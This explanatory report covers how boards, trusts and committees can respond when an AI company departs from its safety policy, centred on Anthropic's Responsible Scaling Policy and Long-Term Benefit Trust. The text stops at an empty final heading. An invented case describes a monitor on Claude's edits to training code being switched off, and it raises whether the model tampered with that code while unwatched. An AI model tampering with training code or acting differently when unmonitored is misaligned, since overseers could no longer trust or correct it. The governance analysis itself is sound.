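# When an AI company departs from its safety policy: what boards, trusts and committees can do

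## What a safety policy is, and who inside a company can enforce it

A frontier AI safety policy sets out how a company that builds advanced AI models will keep them from contributing to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect in September 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted its Preparedness Framework within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published policies as of December 2025 in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

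The company's central promise is that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place before the company goes further. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it could give someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

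Anthropic has since loosened its version of the promise. When it rewrote the RSP in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that a company acting alone might be unable to put some of the planned higher-level safeguards in place. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and declines to commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

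### Three kinds of departure

An AI company can depart from its safety policy by plainly breaching it, by acting on a disputed reading of it, or by changing it before doing something the old text would have forbidden.

In a plain breach, the company fails to meet a requirement whose meaning nobody disputes. Anthropic (2026) lists a small one in its log of RSP updates. In 2024, it finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.

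Vague wording in a safety policy leaves room for disagreement about what it requires. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached, so two careful people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the company may release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the companies' policies, identifies discretionary language as a recurring pattern. Test results can also be inconclusive. Anthropic found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models clearly approached a threshold, but no test could settle whether they had crossed it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, makes the judgment calls on what the policy means and is also responsible for carrying it out.

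A company does not breach its safety policy if it amends the policy before doing something the old version prohibited. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and the same month it activated safeguards at that level for the first time. Anthropic called the revision minor, and outsiders cannot tell from the policy's change log whether the company would have failed the earlier standard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, notes that laboratories revise their commitments unilaterally. At Anthropic, the board must at least approve amendments, but it considers a breach only if someone reports it.

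### Why the first remedy is internal

A member of the public who learns that a company has departed from its safety policy usually has no grounds to sue. A voluntary policy is not a contract, because nobody outside the company gives anything in return for it, and publishing it does not by itself give readers a right to enforce it. Outsiders also know little about whether companies comply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), external assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because no standardised audit exists. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper arguing for such audits, found it often unclear whether companies adhere to their own frameworks.

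Some laws can apply indirectly when an AI company breaks a safety commitment. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat a broken AI commitment as deception. The agency judges a statement by its net impression on an ordinary consumer. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), a note from the law firm Cooley, warns of securities and fraud claims where a company's published framework and its other statements diverge. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts may treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence suit. California's SB 53 goes further and requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

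But a negligence suit requires an injury, a deception case requires a misleading statement, and a statute requires an official willing to enforce it. Most of this legal action comes after a model is released. Before the release, the people who know that a safeguard is missing are employees. They can report the suspected departure from policy to executives and, either through those executives or directly, to a board, trust or committee with power over the decision.

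### What directors may decide, and what they must watch

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. A chief executive who approves model releases does so because the board has left that decision to them, and the board can take it back. The board can also give the decision to a committee, which must consist of directors and may exercise nearly all the board's powers within the terms the board sets. The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters on which stockholders must vote. A group of safety staff can only advise, unless someone with authority has delegated a decision to it.

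People who are not directors can gain power in other ways. A company's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, may give some of the board's powers to someone else or give one class of stock the right to elect directors. Anthropic used a special class of stock to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose a majority of the board. A provision in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter also lets a company agree by contract with a stockholder not to take a specified action without consent.

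Directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. The State of Delaware's summary, *The Delaware Way*, explains that under the business judgment rule a court will not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by a board without conflicts, even if it turns out badly. Courts step in over carelessness only when it amounts to gross negligence, and the charter may shield directors from paying damages for it. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. So a board that reads the evidence and then approves a release contrary to the safety policy has probably breached neither duty, and a board whose officers wrongly told it that the safeguards were ready may face even less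 risk of liability.

Directors' duty of loyalty includes a duty to oversee the company, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Directors violate it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central compliance risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore the reports they receive through it.

The leading example is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a stockholder's suit against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. The company received ten positive tests for listeria during 2014, and according to the complaint none of them came up at a board meeting that year. Three people died in the outbreak that followed. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" to a company with essentially one product, yet on the facts alleged the board had no committee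 for it and no protocol requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that managers briefed them regularly on operations and that the company had safety manuals and government inspections, but neither was a system for telling the board about food safety. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a later claim against Teligent's directors that survived on similar allegations, including the lack of a formal protocol for raising regulatory problems with the board.

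The duty of oversight requires much less of directors once they have a working system. A suit over Boeing's earlier 737 MAX crashes survived a motion to dismiss and ended in 2021 in one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Stockholders sued again after a door plug blew off another 737 in 2024, but the Court of Chancery dismissed that case on 14 August 2026. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and Weiden, points to a change in board oversight, with two committees now meeting regularly on safety and compliance and reporting to the full board. Federal auditors had alleged 97 instances of noncompliance after the accident, but the court treated the board's response to the warnings it received as business judgment. Yim, Cohen and Weiden contrast this with a 2025 case about Regions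 Bank, in which a claim survived because the directors appeared to have put off ending illegal practices for a year and a half while they looked for replacement revenue.

How any of this applies to AI is unsettled. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026), a post about AI systems that improve themselves, says their safety could plausibly be treated as "mission critical" but that no court has yet said so. It also stresses that Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risk unless they ignored red flags in bad faith or the company broke the law. That is a serious obstacle to a claim based on a safety policy alone, because a company does not break the law merely by breaking its own voluntary rules. Such a claim is easier to argue where SB 53 covers the developer. Officers can also be liable. Under a 2023 decision about McDonald's,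 they must report red flags in their own area to the board, so a head of safety who withheld a bad result could face a claim.

Few of these suits reach trial. The CLS Blue Sky Blog, run by Columbia Law School, describes the case against Meta's leaders that opened in July 2025 as perhaps the first *Caremark* claim involving a public company director to do so. For safety policies, the doctrine is a good reason to build reporting lines to the board, but it gives stockholders little control over what directors do with the reports.

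### Public benefit corporations and charities

OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form of company meant to leave more room for safety. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the company's outside lawyers.

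This protects directors who hold back a profitable model, but it hardly compels them to do so. A director's decision about the balance satisfies the duty to stockholders and the company if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so a person endangered by a model cannot sue over how directors strike the balance.

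Stockholders can sue if they own enough shares. The plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a company listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. Financial Times headlines collected by the CLS Blue Sky Blog in November 2026 put Anthropic's target value in its public offering at $1.4 trillion and its offer price at $83 a share. Two percent of that value is $28 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares at the offer price. A listing therefore allows far more investors to sue, but it does not make the legal standard easier to meet.

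A charity has no stockholders. Donors give it assets for a purpose, and the public it is meant to benefit is too large and indefinite for an ordinary member to bring a claim. The state attorney general therefore acts for the public, and can investigate whether a charity's directors are using its assets for their intended purpose, object to a sale or restructuring that would divert them, and go to court if necessary. OpenAI falls under this supervision because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its for-profit company. The Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to halt a release, is part of the nonprofit's board. However, an attorney general oversees a charity's purpose and assets, and does not ordinarily review individual product launches.

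### Four questions about any overseer

What a board, trust or committee can do about a departure depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does it learn of the departure in time?
2. Can it block the decision?
3. Can it reverse the decision afterwards?
4. Who can enforce what it decides?

Larkfield, an invented company, plans to release a model on Thursday. Its safety policy forbids the release until outside testers have attacked the model's safeguards "under realistic conditions of use". On Monday, an engineer notices that the testers worked only in English, although a third of Larkfield's customers write in other languages. The head of safety thinks the English results apply to other languages and considers the condition met. The engineer disagrees, but the chief executive approves the release.

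The board's safety committee next meets in three weeks. If the engineer can reach the committee only through the head of safety, it will hear of the dispute after the launch, if at all. It could hear on Tuesday if the engineer were able to contact its chair directly.

The resolution that created the committee determines whether Tuesday is early enough. If the board gave the committee authority over releases, its members can order a halt that evening without a meeting, provided they all consent in writing. If the board made it advisory, they can write to the chief executive and press the full board to meet before Thursday.

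Suppose Larkfield releases the model. The company can withdraw it on Friday if customers can reach it only through the company's own servers. If Larkfield had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, other people would already have copies that no vote could recall. Withdrawing the model also can't undo any help a malicious user got from it on Thursday.

The chief executive might also ignore the order. The committee then needs the support of the full board, which at Larkfield appoints the chief executive and can dismiss one who refuses. If most directors side with the chief executive, the committee needs the support of whoever elects the directors. At an ordinary company, that means the holders of a majority of the voting shares, who can remove the directors but may well prefer the release.

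## How a suspected breach travels inside Anthropic

Anthropic staff who think the company has broken its safety policy can report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to another executive. The board will hear of the report eventually, but no rule requires anyone to stop work while the company looks into it. The chief executive and the RSO make ordinary decisions about risk, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect a majority of the board.

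The rules for both are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026, alongside a separate document on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation.

### What counts as a breach

Many of the firm duties in version 3.4 concern procedure, and some breaches of them would be easy to recognise. For example, Anthropic would break the policy if it punished someone for reporting a concern, or if it went more than six months without publishing a Risk Report, which sets out the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead.

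Breaches involving safeguards are harder to identify. A Risk Report describes the safeguards Anthropic has in place, but the company does not promise to keep every one. It must either follow that description or track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. For lasting changes, it should also make "a strong attempt" to avoid a significant increase in risk.

In an invented case, a Risk Report published on 1 September describes a monitor that checks everything Claude does when it edits the code used to train new models. On 3 September, a team switches the monitor off because it slows their work, and nobody records it. An engineer on another team finds out on 14 September.

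Switching off the monitor was not necessarily a breach. If the team had logged the change and Anthropic had disclosed it in the next Risk Report, the company could argue that it had followed its policy, even if Claude had worked unmonitored for months. The engineer's strongest complaint is that nobody tracked the change.

### From the engineer to the board

The engineer can report this anonymously or by name. Anthropic must let staff choose who receives a report, and the options must include the RSO and an executive outside the RSO's chain of command. According to Anthropic, employees have also been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations since February 2026. The engineer could therefore first ask whether an unrecorded outage matters.

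AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, summarised a published edition of the separate reporting policy. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. AIWI interprets the policy as also allowing reports from some outsiders, such as research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models.

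The engineer might hesitate to choose the RSO, because an employee who complains about a release may be complaining to the person who approved it. The RSO interprets the policy and carries it out, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and proposes changes to it.

If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This rule would clearly apply if the RSO had told the team to switch off the monitor and keep quiet about it, but it is less clear whether it applies when an employee merely thinks the RSO has misread the policy. No similar rule covers complaints about the chief executive, who makes the main risk decisions with the RSO. The other executive on the list may well work for the chief executive.

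Once the report arrives, Anthropic must "promptly investigate", document the report and its findings, and take proportionate corrective action if the report proves correct. The clause does not name an investigator, set a deadline in days, or give the engineer a way to appeal. Suppose the team's manager replies that the outage was too minor to count as a "noteworthy" deviation. The RSO has the authority to interpret that word, and if the RSO agrees with the manager, the company can close the report as unsubstantiated.

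The board would still learn of the report, because Anthropic must update the board every quarter on all reports of potential noncompliance, including those the company rejects. If the next update falls on 30 September, directors would hear about the monitor outage 16 days after the engineer discovered it. If the engineer discovered it on 2 October instead, directors might not hear until 31 December, 90 days later.

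The company must tell the board promptly only if it finds that the report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Both findings come from the company's own investigation, so a slow investigation delays the warning to the board. Under this clause, employees have no guaranteed way to reach a director sooner unless the complaint is about the RSO.

Meanwhile, Claude can go on editing the training code without the monitor. The reporting clause does not require Anthropic to suspend the activity, even when the report alleges a serious danger. The RSO could step in under the power to approve development decisions, and the board could order a halt under its general authority over the company, but neither step is automatic.

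The clause does not mention the LTBT. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly on matters related to its Risk Reports, including safeguards, so the outage might come up in a briefing. A director might also tell them. Otherwise they could learn of it from the next Risk Report, which must discuss noteworthy deviations from the safeguards described in the last one.

The public is even less certain to hear about it. Anthropic "may" announce a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, but does not have to. The engineer could speak out, since Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, but employees must still protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

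### How the reporting rule has changed

These rules give employees more options than version 2.2 did, which took effect in May 2025, but some of the company's duties to disclose breaches have become weaker.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | The RSO | A choice of recipients, including the RSO and an executive who does not report to the RSO |
| Reports about the RSO | A separate policy must provide a way to escalate them to a director | At least one recipient must be a director |
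| Regular updates to the board | "Substantial cases" and overall trends | All reports, every quarter |
| Prompt notice to the board | Any noncompliance that poses a material risk | Substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk |
| Information for the public | Periodic releases about internal reports | Optional notice of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk |

The most useful change is probably the quarterly update on all reports. Under version 2.2, the RSO was responsible for both receiving anonymous reports and telling the board about them, so directors could remain unaware of a complaint that the RSO had wrongly dismissed. Directors should now see, for example, that five employees have complained about the same safeguard, even if the company rejected all five complaints.

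Under version 2.2, however, Anthropic promised to investigate potential breaches whether staff reported them or the company found them another way, and the RSO had to notify the board promptly of any that posed a material risk. The procedure in version 3.4 begins when the company receives a report. If a routine internal review had uncovered the missing monitor and the risk was material, version 2.2 would have required the RSO to tell the board promptly. The new clause contains no such express duty. Anthropic might tell the board anyway, but an employee who wanted to be sure would have to file a report about a problem the company already knew of.

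Anthropic had also said it would periodically release information to the public on internal reports of possible noncompliance, but version 3.4 only permits it to give notice. It had also promised that when the RSO or chief executive resolved an unintended ambiguity, it would aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Version 3.4 drops that promise but keeps the RSO's power to interpret the policy, so outsiders are less likely to find out how the RSO has read a vague rule.

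Neither version's reporting clause requires work to stop during an investigation. Version 2.2 had rules elsewhere for restricting deployment and training when the required safeguards were missing, but Anthropic dropped those rules in its February 2026 rewrite.

### Ordinary decisions about risk

Most risky decisions never prompt a complaint. Anthropic makes them while preparing its Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months.

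Under section 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback as well. The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how the company will proceed with developing and deploying its models. After approving the report, they must promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the LTBT.

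Under version 2.2, if the chief executive and RSO decided to deploy a model, Anthropic had to share the decision and the supporting evidence with directors and trustees "before moving forward". This gave neither group a veto, but it gave directors a chance to use their existing board powers. Version 3.4 requires only prompt notice after approval. If Anthropic released a model on the day the two executives approved the report, directors might not read staff objections until after customers had started using the model.

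If Anthropic releases a new model between Risk Reports that is significantly more capable than the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model. If it uses a model only internally and decides that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has analysed before, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision. The rule for sending Risk Reports to the board and the LTBT does not mention these separate analyses.

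In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggested requiring the board to sign off before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level of capability. They thought this would impose little burden and make the company meaningfully more accountable. It would also solve the timing problem, because Anthropic could not release such a model until directors had seen the evidence. Version 3.4 of the RSP has no such general requirement.

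Anthropic can also be more cautious than its policy requires. Since April 2026, the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause even when none of its commitments requires it. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A voluntary pause depends on the company's leadership, which can also end it.

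### When Anthropic points to its rivals

The chief executive and RSO can approve a Risk Report by themselves unless "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In that case, both the board and the LTBT must also explicitly approve it. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models pose much the same risk.

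Suppose a new Anthropic model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack by one in 1,000 if no other company had a similar one. If two rivals already sold models that would help an attacker almost as much, releasing it would raise the chance by only one in 20,000. An increase of one in 1,000 might be a good reason to hold the model back, but the smaller increase makes a release look much more acceptable. Every company could use the same reasoning, though, and together they could create a risk that none of them would defend on its own.

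Under the approval rule, the executives must persuade two other bodies before they rely on that reasoning. If either refuses, the company cannot go ahead without breaking its policy. This gives the LTBT more power than it had before. In version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. That option appeared in a footnote to the rule on changing the policy, which required the board's approval but only consultation with the LTBT. The same rule still governs changes to the policy.

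The difficulty is deciding when the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role". If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on marginal risk, it must use a Risk Report to compare its safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But if the argument played only a minor role, a report could contain all of this without needing either body's approval.

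The policy does not name anyone to make that distinction. In practice it probably falls to the RSO, who interprets the policy and is one of the two people whose authority the rule limits. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could argue mainly that the absolute risk is low and mention competitors only as supporting evidence. The board and LTBT receive the report after it is approved and could then object that they should have voted, but the company might already have acted on it.

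### Employees and outside reviewers

Someone who had seen the full evidence would be more likely to notice such a manoeuvre. Anthropic must share the complete, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had to share that version with all staff who held its regular clearance, who now receive a minimally redacted one. The company said it made the change because some information that is important to the risk assessment is too sensitive to circulate widely, especially as its workforce grows.

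Two hundred readers are still a substantial check. In the invented case, one of them might know that the monitor had been off since 3 September and notice that the next Risk Report left this out. But the policy does not require Anthropic to include people from any particular team or people who disagreed with the decision, so the readers could all lack direct knowledge of the problem.

Since April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to require Anthropic to arrange an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. The review may be public or private. Anthropic must consult the board on the choice of reviewers and get the LTBT's approval. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who conduct the review cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there.

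Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether Anthropic has withheld too much from the public version. They cannot block a release, and their comments may arrive more than a month after the chief executive and RSO have made their decision. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish the full review before the board and LTBT consider the report, but it has not committed to this.

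Unless the LTBT requests one, an external review is compulsory only if the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can find that the omissions are that extensive. Williams and Freund criticised version 3.0 for making this trigger too narrow, before the LTBT gained its right to request a review. They worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" when no external review was required.

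Recent events have made the first condition harder to apply. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research, which the company can reach when AI appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. Yet a Risk Report that covered Mythos 5.2 and no more capable model might escape compulsory review, even though Anthropic had declared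 the threshold met.

Anthropic has invited outside scrutiny without waiting for the trigger. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report under terms that let the company veto publication, but Anthropic redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). They could discover a missing safeguard much sooner than someone who reads a Risk Report months later. However, Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to have embedded evaluators, and its reporting clause guarantees a channel only to "Anthropic staff".

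About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. In the monitor case, the reviewer could check whether the company investigated the engineer's report, documented its findings and included the matter in the quarterly update to the board. The review does not cover substantive outcomes, such as whether Claude tampered with the training code while the monitor was off.

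## What Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can and cannot do

The LTBT's trustees read Anthropic's Risk Reports and can call for outside reviews of them, but their main power is to choose most of the company's directors. The directors can halt a release, but in most cases the trustees cannot, so they depend on the directors to do it.

### A trust with no beneficiaries

The LTBT, which Anthropic set up in 2023, is a purpose trust under Delaware law, meaning that it serves an aim rather than beneficiaries. Its aim matches the public benefit named in Anthropic's charter. An ordinary trust usually holds property for particular people, such as a donor's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them.

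Humanity cannot sue the trustees, so Anthropic's lawyers gave that right to others. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post from 2024, quotes a passage by Morley and colleagues, the trust's legal designers, saying that the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. If the trustees learned of a serious departure from the safety policy and did nothing, the parties with a clear right to complain would be the company that had departed from its policy and the investors who might profit from the departure.

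The trust's power comes from a single share of stock. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company created a special class, Class T, and issued it only to the trust. The trust held 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one without changing their rights. The share pays nothing, so the trust makes no money from a successful model. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits.

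### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. By late October 2026 four of the seats had occupants:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
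- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology

Chris Stubbs joined the trust in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar had joined the trust only in January (Anthropic, 2026).

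Cuéllar's move points to a gap in the rules on independence. Even if trustees are barred from owning equity, one who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. The move isn't evidence that Cuéllar went easy on anyone, but making former trustees wait a year or two before joining the company would remove the doubt with little downside.

Critics have worried more about whether the trustees know enough about AI safety. The first trustees included Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, whom *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* calls the trust's two AI safety experts. Both had left by the end of May 2024, and the trust had not yet replaced them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the problem persists. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that the current trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI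 safety body.

That seems right about the four current members, whose careers have been in global health, national security, economics and physics. Their backgrounds matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. As able generalists, they can tell that an executive ignored a clear rule, but they will find it much harder to judge whether a test of a model's ability to help build a weapon was too weak to support the company's conclusion. For that, they may have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers.

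### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic gave the trust control of board seats in stages. Morley and colleagues described a five-seat board on which the trust would elect one director at first and eventually three. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

The board later grew to seven seats, of which the trust fills four. A pseudonymous writer set out who held them on 7 October 2026, in loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*:

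| Who elected the director | Seats | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LTBT | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred stockholders, who are investors | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

Anthropic had not said that the trust chose Liddell, but loops inferred it by elimination.

On this count, the trust's directors have outnumbered the others for only 38 days. Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave them four of the seven seats, but Jay Kreps, another of the trust's choices, resigned on 22 May. The trust had not replaced Kreps by 7 October.

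What happened next is less certain. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from 27 October, mentions Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan and no fourth trust-elected director, though it does not try to list the whole board. Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator describe the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members, which counts empty seats, so a trust can have the right to a majority without its directors being a majority of those serving.

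### What happens in a three–three vote

Suppose the chief executive and the RSO approve a release, but the three directors elected by the trust think it breaks the safety policy. They propose that the board halt the release, and the other three directors vote against the proposal.

The company's certificate of incorporation lets the chief executive break a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director, so in a tie he would decide the appeal against a release he had approved. His approval would probably not count as a conflict, which in company law usually means a personal stake in the outcome, such as a financial one.

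The casting vote makes no practical difference in this example, because a proposal that gets only half the votes would normally fail anyway. It matters far more when the executives need the board to approve something. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, while the trust has only a right to be consulted. With one of the trust's board seats empty, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi could weaken the policy over the objections of every director the trust had elected, because the vote would be tied three to three and the chief executive would have the casting vote.

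A fourth trust-elected director would end this, because the four could halt the release or reject the amendment by four votes to three. They would all have to agree, since one of them siding with the executives would reverse the result.

The trustees could restore their majority by filling the vacancy, and loops urged them to "get on" with it. A careful search for a director can reasonably take months, and a bad appointment would do lasting harm. But until the trust fills the empty seat, it does not have a majority in practice, and a dispute over a release may last only a few days.

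### Directors are not the trust's delegates

Even with all four seats filled, the trustees cannot tell their directors how to vote. Every Anthropic director has the same legal duties, whoever elected them. A director who followed the trustees' instructions without exercising independent judgment would risk breaching those duties.

The trustees may well choose directors who share their priorities, but they can be wrong about how someone will act under pressure. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell served in the Trump White House. Any of them could read the evidence on a model and conclude in good faith that Anthropic should release it. If the trustees disagreed, their remedy would be to replace that director.

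Suppose the trustees hear on Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Thursday without a safeguard its policy requires. They can ask the board to intervene. If one of their directors refuses, they can remove that director and elect someone else, and the new board would then have to meet by Wednesday. Replacing a director could in principle be quick, because only one share's vote is needed. But the trustees would have to find someone willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies during a dispute, and that person would have only a day or two to understand the evidence well enough to make an informed decision.

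The trustees would also have to agree among themselves. With one seat empty, the four of them could split evenly.

So the power to remove directors is better suited to influencing the board over time than to stopping a particular release. A director who knows that the trustees care about safety has a reason to ask hard questions before a release. If the trustees discover in March that the board allowed a release in January that seriously departed from the safety policy, they can't undo that release, but they can change the board before the next one.

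The known uses of this power are appointments. Kreps resigned, and loops presumed that the reason was a conflict of interest.

KSL reports that when Anthropic filed to go public, the only members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, two of the directors chosen by the trust. The committee gives safety a regular place on the board's agenda, but it could stop a release by itself only if the full board had given it that authority.

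### Decisions the trust can block or must hear about

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its registration statement, or S-1, which describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust can elect and remove the Class T directors, and says that Class T stock has no other vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the S-1 explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the company's leaders on major decisions, but the leaders can reject the advice.

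The trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions, which Anthropic described in 2023 as those that could significantly alter the company or its business. loops gives two examples from the certificate in force in early October 2026, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Transferring a model probably means handing over the model itself, for instance by selling it, and would not cover an ordinary release in which customers use Claude on servers that Anthropic controls.

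Advance notice gives the trustees time to act through the board. If Anthropic planned to sell its best model to another company, the trustees would hear of it beforehand and could press their directors to vote against the sale. The right to notice would not itself let them block it.

Blocking rights are stronger, and the trust has at least two. First, under the September 2026 certificate, Anthropic needed the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, a change that would have ended the trust's power over the board. Second, the safety policy gives the trust a vote on Risk Reports that rely heavily on the marginal-risk argument. The second right is easier to lose, because the board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

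The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 that the trust could also block important company decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not then disclosed. Since Class T has no general vote, any such power would have to be a separate right to consent to particular actions. Its value in a dispute over safety would depend on which actions it covered. A veto over mergers, for example, could stop a buyer from acquiring Anthropic and discarding its safety policy, but it would not let the trust stop an imminent release.

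### What the founders gained when Anthropic went public

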